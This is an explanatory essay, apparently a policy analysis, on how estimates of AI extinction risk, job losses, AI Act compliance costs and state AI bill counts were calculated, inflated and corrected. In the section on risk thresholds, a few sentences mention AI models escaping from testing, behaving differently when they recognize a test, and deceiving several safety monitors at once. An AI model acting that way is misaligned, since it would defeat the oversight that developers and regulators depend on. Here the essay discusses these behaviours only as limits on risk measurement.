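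Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower than that. They calculate that, if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a trillion forecasts to tell reliably from Brier scores which forecaster was better. With the logarithmic score, another common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million. They conclude that this kind of exaggeration is undetectable in practice.

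That goes too far, because it assumes that people look only at the overall score. Somebody could look only at the second forecaster's predictions of exactly 1%. If those predictions were right, about 16 events would happen in every 1,600, but only about 8 would. That difference is enough to make people suspicious, and seeing it takes roughly 160,000 forecasts altogether instead of a trillion. The objection still works for extinction, since nobody has 1,600 comparable questions about AI catastrophes whose answers will soon be known.

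Forecasters can still answer questions about the nearer future, which Narayanan and Kapoor favour. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how long it would take AI to prove theorems good enough for top mathematics journals, and the combined answer was 22 years. OpenAI's models were producing groundbreaking mathematics within about three years. Anyone who relied on these researchers for the pace of progress would have been badly misled, so their other answers deserve some suspicion too.

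This doesn't show whether their estimates of extinction were too high or too low. Underestimating progress suggests that dangerous abilities may come sooner, but a forecaster who is right about abilities may still be wrong about whether people can control them. Questions about nearer events can also measure the wrong thing. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040. Forecasters put the probability at 96%, but the question defines matching human intelligence by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Better questions might be how many models will escape from testing next year, or how long developers will take to notice. These would test some of the judgment needed to forecast a catastrophe, and people would know the answers in time to use them.

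### When a precaution is worth its cost

A government doesn't always need an exact probability. Let *p* be the probability of a catastrophe without some precaution, *L* the loss it would cause, *r* the share of the risk that the precaution removes, and *C* the precaution's cost. The expected loss is *pL* without the precaution and *p*(1 − *r*)*L* with it. The precaution therefore saves *prL* on average, and is worthwhile if that is more than it costs:

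p > C / (rL)

For a rough example, value each of 8 billion lives at $1.25 million, so that extinction would be a loss of $10,000 trillion. Suppose a long pause in AI development would cost $100 trillion in lost growth and halve the risk. The break-even probability is:

100 / (0.5 × 10,000) = 2%

| Source of the estimate | p | Expected saving | Is the pause worthwhile? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters' median | 0.38% | $19 trillion | No |
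| Tournament experts' median | 3% | $150 trillion | Yes |
| 2023 survey median | 5% | $250 trillion | Yes |
| 2023 survey mean | 16.2% | $810 trillion | Yes |

So the verdict flips depending on whom the government believes, and on whether it uses a survey's median or its mean in cases where those fall on opposite sides of 2%. (The tournament's estimates are for extinction by 2100, while this survey question had no deadline, but that makes little difference here.)

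Suppose a law requiring AI companies to report near misses costs them $200 million, but what officials learn from the reports prevents $300 million of damage from ordinary hacking. The net cost is minus $100 million, so the law is worthwhile at any estimate from LeCun's zero to Yampolskiy's 99%, provided that it doesn't make a catastrophe more likely. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this kind of policy, which helps even if the risk is negligible. The same reader asked whether policies should also be good enough if the risk is high. At 16%, a reporting law would still be worth having, but nobody should assume it is enough.

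Probabilities therefore matter most for expensive precautions, where the decision to act depends on which estimate is right. These decisions also most need a good explanation, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is hard to dismiss. A break-even figure helps a little, because politicians can argue about whether the risk is clearly above 2% without pretending to know whether it is 5% or 16%.

The surveys also cover only one of the formula's four quantities. If the pause removed 5% of the risk instead of half, the break-even probability would rise from 2% to 20%. If the pause increased the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect of restrictions, no probability would justify it. If *L* included everyone who might ever be born, and so became a thousand times larger, the break-even probability would fall to 0.002%. Narayanan and Kapoor compare counting these possible future lives to Pascal's wager,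 the argument that even a tiny chance of God's existence makes belief worthwhile because the reward is infinite. They are right that a large enough *L* can justify almost anything, and a government should at least state which lives it has counted.

Another reader pointed out that *p* depends on how much prevention the estimate assumes. People usually estimate the chance of an asteroid strike as though nobody would try to prevent it, so the figure can be used to work out what prevention could save. AI companies make their products more controllable as part of ordinary development, and it isn't obvious how much of that work an estimate should leave out. A respondent who says 5% may be assuming that governments will take strong precautions. If so, an official who uses the 5% to argue that precautions are unnecessary is relying on a figure that already includes their benefit.

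### Risk thresholds

A *risk threshold* is a stated level of probability and severity of harm above which an activity is unacceptable. Some industries have legal or regulatory limits based on probability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* quotes American aviation rules under which the chance of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should be at most one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators call a risk of killing a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year, and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

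At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. They could define these by risk, by a model's abilities or in other ways, and have mostly used abilities. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, proposes using limits on risk to set limits on abilities. Suppose a regulator decides that no model may raise the yearly chance of a successful biological attack by more than 0.01 percentage points. Analysts would list the steps an attacker has to take and estimate how much a model could help with each. From this they would work out which abilities would push the risk over the limit and which safeguards would bring it back down. The developer would then test its model for those abilities and, if it found them, add the safeguards.

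This still requires someone to estimate the risk, but not again for every release. Koessler and colleagues worry that a risk limit gives companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates. If a company had to show before each launch that the risk was below 0.01 points, it could change a few doubtful assumptions until its estimate fell below the limit. It would have less room to do that with an ability test that others had agreed on beforehand.

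They also see good reasons to set a risk limit. Without one, a company can choose an ability threshold that suits its next product, and nobody can tell whether the required safeguards are too strict or not strict enough. Setting a limit also requires somebody to decide how to weigh harms against benefits and how much to spend on reducing the danger. They think regulators have the most right to make those choices. But while estimates remain so unreliable, they want risk limits to inform decisions, including where to put an ability threshold, without settling them.

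If a direct rule applied the British nuclear limits to AI, the decision would depend on which estimate the regulator used. A 5% chance of extinction within 100 years, the median answer to one of the survey's questions, averages 0.05% a year. That is five times the level British regulators call unacceptable, so the regulator would have to forbid AI development. The superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100 averages about 0.005% a year. That is half the unacceptable level but still about 50 times the level British regulators call broadly acceptable, so the regulator could allow development with precautions. The comparison is generous to AI, since people usually demand a lower risk from something that could kill everyone than from something that might kill one person.

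Aircraft engineers can't wait a billion hours to see whether a new design meets its limit either, so they test the parts and combine the results. If one system fails once in 10,000 hours and its backup fails once in 100,000, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in a billion. Engineers can check the failure rates in the laboratory and in service, and investigators study each accident for causes that could disable both systems together.

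AI developers have no comparable failure rates for their safeguards. They can count how often a monitor catches bad behaviour in a test, but a model that recognizes the test may behave differently elsewhere. They also can't safely multiply the failure rates of two safeguards to get the chance that both fail, because a model that can deceive one monitor may be able to deceive the other for the same reason. Unlike engine failures, attacks are deliberate, and a human attacker will look for the weakest safeguard. Each new model may also have abilities that the last one lacked, so years of safe operation are weaker evidence of safety than they are for an aircraft whose design stays the same.

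Koessler and colleagues would let risk limits play a more direct part if the estimates improve. Better records of near misses, which the three state laws mostly don't require, would help improve the estimates, much as small asteroid impacts help astronomers estimate how often large ones happen. The comparison is imperfect because AI systems, unlike asteroids, become more capable from year to year, but regulators could at least learn how often each kind of safeguard fails.

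## Estimates of jobs lost, compliance costs and numbers of bills

People can check a forecast of job losses or compliance costs within a few years, unlike a probability of extinction. In debates about AI, politicians and lobbyists have cited estimates that it threatens 47% of American jobs, that it threatens nearly 100 million of them, that the EU's AI Act would cost Europe €31 billion, and that American states had proposed more than 1,000 AI bills. No rule depended on any of these figures. Critics soon found serious faults in how people calculated or used them, but the corrections seldom reached as many people as the original figures.

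### How 70 labels became 47% of jobs

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated that about 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation by computers. Frey is an economist and Osborne a machine learning researcher, both at Oxford. They and a group of experts labelled 70 occupations by hand, with 1 if computers could do the job and 0 if they couldn't. A government database describes how much each occupation requires abilities like persuasion, originality and finger dexterity. Frey and Osborne fitted a model that linked those descriptions to the labels, then used it to give 702 occupations a probability of automation. They counted everyone in an occupation that scored above 0.7 as at high risk.

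Osborne's slides describe a sensible check. The researchers fitted the model to 35 of the labelled occupations, and it predicted the other 35 accurately across 100 random splits. So the labels were consistent with one another, but experts who overestimated computers in a consistent way would have passed the same check. The American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence* adds that choosing the occupations the experts felt surest about doesn't remove a bias they all share. The model also overruled some of the labels:

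| Occupation | Label by hand | Model's probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data entry keyers | 1 | 0.99 |
| Waiters and waitresses | 0 | 0.94 |
| Economists | 0 | 0.43 |
| Judicial law clerks | 1 | 0.41 |
| Clergy | 0 | 0.01 |

The United States has more than two million waiters, so that one disagreement accounts for more than one of the 47 percentage points.

A bigger problem is that the method treats everyone in an occupation alike. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn published another estimate in a working paper for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They used a survey in which individual workers described their tasks. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98% chance of automation, but about three-quarters of those clerks worked in teams or had face-to-face contact. Using the same 70% cutoff, the OECD paper put 9% of American jobs at high risk.

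Part of the fivefold gap comes from the cutoff. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers, 30 with a 95% chance of automation and 70 with a 66% chance. The average is about 75%, so counting by occupation puts all 100 workers at high risk, while counting by worker puts only 30 at high risk. The expected number of automated jobs is about 75 either way.

President Obama's economic advisers used Frey and Osborne's scores in February 2016, before the OECD paper came out. They combined the scores with wage data and found that 83% of jobs paying under $20 an hour would come under pressure from automation, compared with 4% of those paying over $40. The White House repeated this in December in *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, but it also gave the OECD's figure and said estimates ranged from 9% to 47%. The correction had reached officials within months, but it made little difference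 to their advice. They mainly recommended improving education, training and support for people who lose their jobs, which either number could have justified.

Frey and Osborne said they weren't estimating how many jobs computers would actually take, and they gave only a loose period of a decade or two. Many people quoted their 47% figure as a forecast anyway. American payrolls grew from about 137 million jobs in 2013 to about 159 million in 2025. This growth counts against the prediction that nearly half of jobs would soon disappear, but it doesn't refute an estimate of which jobs are technically vulnerable.

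### Nearly 100 million jobs, according to ChatGPT

In October 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders's staff published a more alarming figure. Senate HELP Committee minority staff's *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (2025) projected that AI and automation could replace 97 million American jobs in ten years, or "nearly 100 million" in its subtitle. The staff reached the number in five steps:

1. They took 15,638 task descriptions, covering 774 occupations, from the government's database.
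2. They asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, whether technology could do each task within ten years. The possible answers were not at all, with a human involved, partly or fully.
3. They averaged the ratings for each occupation, counting core tasks twice as heavily as supplemental ones.
4. They converted the average into a percentage of workers displaced.
5. They multiplied that percentage by the number of people in the occupation in 2023 and added up the results.

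A chatbot guessed that 89% of about 3.7 million fast food and counter workers would lose their jobs. The resulting figure, 3,310,372 lost jobs, is far more exact than a guess can justify. The estimated total across occupations is nearly two-thirds of all the jobs in the country.

The fourth step is the weakest. If a machine can do half of a nurse's tasks, a hospital won't necessarily employ half as many nurses, because someone still has to do the other half and cheaper care may attract more patients. The staff also didn't publish the weights they gave the two middle ratings. If GPT-4.1 had answered "with a human involved" for every task in an occupation of a million people, the estimate would be 250,000 lost jobs at a weight of 25% and 750,000 at a weight of 75%. The staff reported no test of the ratings, not even a limited one like Frey and Osborne's.

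They acknowledged some of these limitations, writing that the analysis had "all the inherent limitations of ChatGPT" and described one possible future. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Releases Report on Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* announced the figure the same day Sanders published an op-ed in Fox News. The caveats didn't appear in the headlines, though Axios' *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds* (2025) mentioned ChatGPT a few lines into the story.

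The staff also overstated an estimate from the bank Goldman Sachs. They quoted the bank as predicting the worldwide loss of "300 million full-time jobs to automation". Goldman had written that AI could expose the equivalent of that many jobs to automation, and its economists expected AI to assist most of the affected workers rather than replace them.

The report called for a 32-hour working week with no loss of pay, a tax on robots, seats for workers on company boards and stronger unions. ChatGPT's estimate of job losses gave Sanders a new argument for policies he already supported. He had introduced a bill for the 32-hour week in March 2024, well before the estimate.

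### What employment figures showed by late 2026

Losing 97 million jobs in ten years would mean losing an average of almost 10 million a year. The measured changes so far are much smaller. Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) reports a November study by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research organisation. The study found that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. It also found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would have predicted.

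The researchers named AI only as a possible cause, and they were right to be careful. GPT-4 was a month old in April 2023, so AI can hardly explain the start of the decline. Interest rates had risen sharply, and technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic were cutting back. Unlike the fall of 700,000, the figure of 1.5 million also depends on how fast white-collar work would otherwise have grown, which nobody can observe.

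They found that the gap came from reduced hiring, not layoffs. If AI is responsible, the layoff totals that politicians quote will miss most of its effect. For instance, in a report on AI and jobs, the Office of Rep. Foushee (2025) cited the 153,074 job cuts that American employers announced in October 2025, the highest October total since 2003. That total covers cuts for every reason. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which compiled the total, attributed about 31,000 of the cuts to AI.

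These figures give some support to Sanders's general worry but very little to his number. Most of the ten years remain, and AI can already do much more than it could when his staff consulted GPT-4.1, so losses could still accelerate. The shortfall has appeared in office work, which is not where most people expected it. In 2016 the White House thought the danger was greatest for low-paid workers, and fast food workers were at the top of the Sanders list.

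### How a Commission study became €31 billion

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it also published a study of the likely costs. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, imagined an average AI system worth €170,000 and estimated what a company would pay each year to make it comply:

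| Item | Yearly cost |
| --- | --- |
| 20,581.5 minutes of administrative work at €32 an hour | €10,977 |
| A fifth of an employee's time to supervise the system | €12,800 |
| Security testing | €5,000 |
| Additional data | €500 |
| Total | €29,277 |

That is 17.2% of the system's value. To get a total for Europe, they divided forecast AI investment by €170,000 to find the number of systems, then multiplied by €29,277. This is the same as taking 17.2% of the investment. Their higher forecast for the EU adds up to €182 billion for 2021 to 2025:

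€182 billion × 0.172 ≈ €31.3 billion

For Renda and colleagues this figure was an intermediate step, because it assumed that the requirements applied to every AI system in Europe and that no company already met any of them. They then reduced it to allow for what companies did anyway, and assumed that only 10% of systems would count as high-risk, the category the main requirements cover. That summer the Center for Data Innovation, part of a pro-industry American think tank, published *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*. In it, the center's analyst Benjamin Mueller cited the Commission's own assessment as his starting point.

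The next table repeats the multiplication with different shares of AI investment.

| Share of AI that is high-risk | Companies start from nothing | Allowing for existing practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | €31.3 billion | €24.2 billion |
| 35% | €11.0 billion | €8.5 billion |
| 15% | €4.7 billion | €3.6 billion |
| 10% | €3.1 billion | €2.4 billion |
| 5% | €1.6 billion | €1.2 billion |

CEPS, the Brussels research institute that led the study, objected in September. Its *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) said the €31 billion figure "grossly exaggerates" the cost and pointed to both missing adjustments. The Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI systems to be high-risk.

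Mueller told Tech Monitor that the 10% was arbitrary, and that the sectors the Act treated as high-risk made up 35% of the European economy. But a 35% share gives €11 billion, which doesn't support the original figure. Using 35% also overstates the Act's reach, because the Act covers only particular uses within a sector. A school that uses AI to grade students is using a high-risk system, but its other software may not be high-risk.

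Mueller was right that the 10% was a guess. Renda and colleagues wrote that the true share was unknown, and CEPS accepted that other researchers could challenge the estimate. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Mueller said that "the debate rests on" this fraction. The table supports his claim, since lowering the share from 100% to 10% cuts the cost by a factor of ten, while the allowance for existing practice cuts it by less than a quarter.

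The smaller estimates also left out some costs. Renda and colleagues separately calculated the cost of certifying high-risk systems, and adding it raises their €2.4 billion estimate to €4.4 billion. The European Commission's summary for lawmakers put the total cost of compliance at €100 million to €500 million by 2025, although the study the Commission had paid for gave €347 million to €726 million for that year, excluding certification.

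### Which parts of the cost estimate survived

Some reports had begun to omit the conditions on the 17% figure before Mueller used it. In April 2021 the legal information service DataGuidance ran a headline saying that compliance would cost 17% of total AI investment. Tech Monitor covered both sides of the dispute carefully but got another of Mueller's numbers wrong. He had predicted compliance costs of €10.9 billion a year by 2025, which Tech Monitor reported as a €10.9 billion fall in investment over five years.

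The correction had only a partial effect. In March 2022, six months after CEPS's reply, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, asked for a new impact assessment. His *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* (2022) omitted the €31 billion figure but repeated that the Act could affect 35% of the economy and that one requirement would cut an average small firm's profits by 40%.

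The 40% figure is based on a firm with sales of €10 million and a profit of €1 million that must spend €400,000 on a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for checking its products. Mueller had written "up to €400,000", which Voss changed to "at least €400,000". The €400,000 seems to come from adding the study's highest set-up cost, €330,050, to a year's maintenance at €71,400. Those costs are for a company with 100 employees and no existing system. For a company with 50 employees, which is closer to the small firm Mueller described, the study estimates a first-year cost of €216,000 to €319,000. After that, maintenance would still cost €71,400 a year, or about 7% of profits, because the study assumes that smaller firms pay the same for maintenance as larger ones.

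Voss also argued, more convincingly, that €32 an hour was too little for people who understand both AI and law. Doubling the wage would raise the yearly cost of an average system from €29,277 to about €53,000, which is 31% of the system's value. The wage therefore matters a good deal, though much less than the share of systems covered.

The totals for 2021 to 2025 can never be checked, because the Act came into force only in August 2024 and its main requirements for high-risk systems still did not apply at the end of 2025. Companies spent some money on preparing, but even the €2.4 billion estimate assumed that the rules would start in 2022.

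Mueller and Voss were right that the rules would raise costs. First-year costs of a fifth to a third of profits would be a serious burden on a small firm, even if few firms had to pay them. In 2025 the European Commission itself warned that delays in writing technical standards "risk significantly increasing the compliance costs", and it proposed postponing the high-risk rules.

### From 1,000 bills to 26 laws

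In the spring of 2025 Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* reported that legislators had introduced more than 1,000 "AI-related" bills in the first five months of the year, nearly all of them in the states. That was true, and supporters of the moratorium used the number to warn of a confusing patchwork of state laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium anyway. Afterwards the law firm Goodwin (2025) wrote of more than 1,000 "AI regulatory bills", which is a much stronger claim. It added that about 20% of the previous year's bills had become law.

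*Mythbusting the supposed 1,000+ AI state bills*, by the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, went through the bills. Adler found that roughly 40% weren't really about AI. About 90% of the others placed no specific requirements on AI developers, and some helped the industry. With Goodwin's 20%, that gives:

1,000 × 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 12 laws

This is only a rough guide, since bills that regulate developers may be less likely to pass than bills that fund a university course. Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, gives a count for the whole of 2025:

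| State AI bills in 2025 | Number | Share of those introduced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Introduced | 1,136 | 100% |
| Enacted | 136 | 12% |
| Enacted and directly regulating AI companies | 26 | 2% |

Hayden also examined 276 laws that states enacted from 2023 to 2025. Forty-three were budget items, such as Iowa's money for AI education, and 82 dealt with deepfakes, meaning fake images or recordings of real people. Only 33, in 12 states, had rules specifically for companies that develop or deploy AI.

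The smaller counts also depend on definitions, though no reasonable definition produces a count near 1,000. Hayden lists 69 consumer protection laws in 28 states, and some of those outside the 33 may still create work for a business. For example, a hospital that has to tell patients when it uses AI bears a cost even if the developer doesn't. Hayden also wrote for the Institute for Family Studies, which wants states to keep their power to protect children online.

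The correction didn't change the argument. In November 2025, President Trump called for a federal standard "instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" (WLF, 2026), and he followed with an executive order a month later. In the spring of 2026, David Sacks, then the administration's AI adviser, cited 1,200 new bills and complained of fifty states "going in fifty different directions". *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump’s opposition to state-level laws* mentions a later tally of more than 1,500.

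Even an accurate count of laws wouldn't show whether they conflict. A company could meet fifty identical laws with one compliance programme but might be unable to obey two contradictory ones. The Carnegie Endowment said in July 2025 that the outcome would depend on whether the states' approaches to frontier AI converged. The approaches have mostly converged. CSIS finds the same four measures in bill after bill, and the strictest bills failed while modest ones passed. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* reports that a federal bill that two members of Congress drafted in June 2026 drew on the state laws. The state laws still differ, for example in their deadlines for reporting incidents, but a company can generally satisfy them all by meeting the strictest requirement.

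People who want Congress to override state laws have a better argument when they estimate the cost of a particular rule. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce cites an estimate that a California regulation on automated decisions will cost businesses over half a billion dollars. Critics can examine that estimate and compare it with the rule's benefits. Crenshaw also says that 65% of small businesses worry about the cost of conflicting laws, but that figure measures worry, not actual costs, and repeated talk of 1,000 bills may have increased that worry.

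The largest cost claim came from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which calculated that a ten-year pause on state rules would save the federal government $600 billion (S&P Global, 2025). Part of its reasoning was that contractors pass their compliance costs on to the government. But $60 billion a year is about 8% of federal contract spending, most of which has little to do with AI. Cheaper contracts could hardly account for more than a small part of the savings, so the rest would have to come from much more speculative sources, such as extra tax revenue from faster growth.

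### Why the large numbers lasted

In each case, somebody counted everything that AI or a law might affect, and other people quoted the total as if all of it would be affected. Estimating what share would actually be affected was harder.

| Larger figure | Narrower figure | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 47% of US jobs | 9% | 5 |
| €31.3 billion | €2.4 billion | 13 |
| 1,136 bills | 26 laws | 44 |

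Some of the narrower figures are no more certain than the broader ones. The 9% comes from a model that started from Frey and Osborne's scores, and the €2.4 billion depends on a guess that 10% of systems are high-risk. Anyone can look up which bills passed, so the error in the bill count is the easiest to correct. Yet it has the largest ratio between the broader and narrower figures, and officials kept making it.

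A correction usually comes with conditions, which make it less suited to a headline. Readers also need a reason to use it. The White House economists of 2016 were surveying the evidence, so they could include both job estimates without weakening their argument. Voss and Sacks were each trying to win a dispute, and the smaller figures would have helped their opponents.

A concern can be valid even if the number attached to it is exaggerated. Critics of the AI Act were right that it would be expensive for some small firms, and their claim has the strongest evidence of any here. Sanders may be right that many people will lose their jobs to AI, but the employment data don't yet distinguish AI from other causes. The people who counted bills were right that states were legislating quickly. They concluded that the states were regulating AI in fifty different ways, but that didn't follow from the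 count, and the laws that states have passed on frontier AI mostly contradict it.
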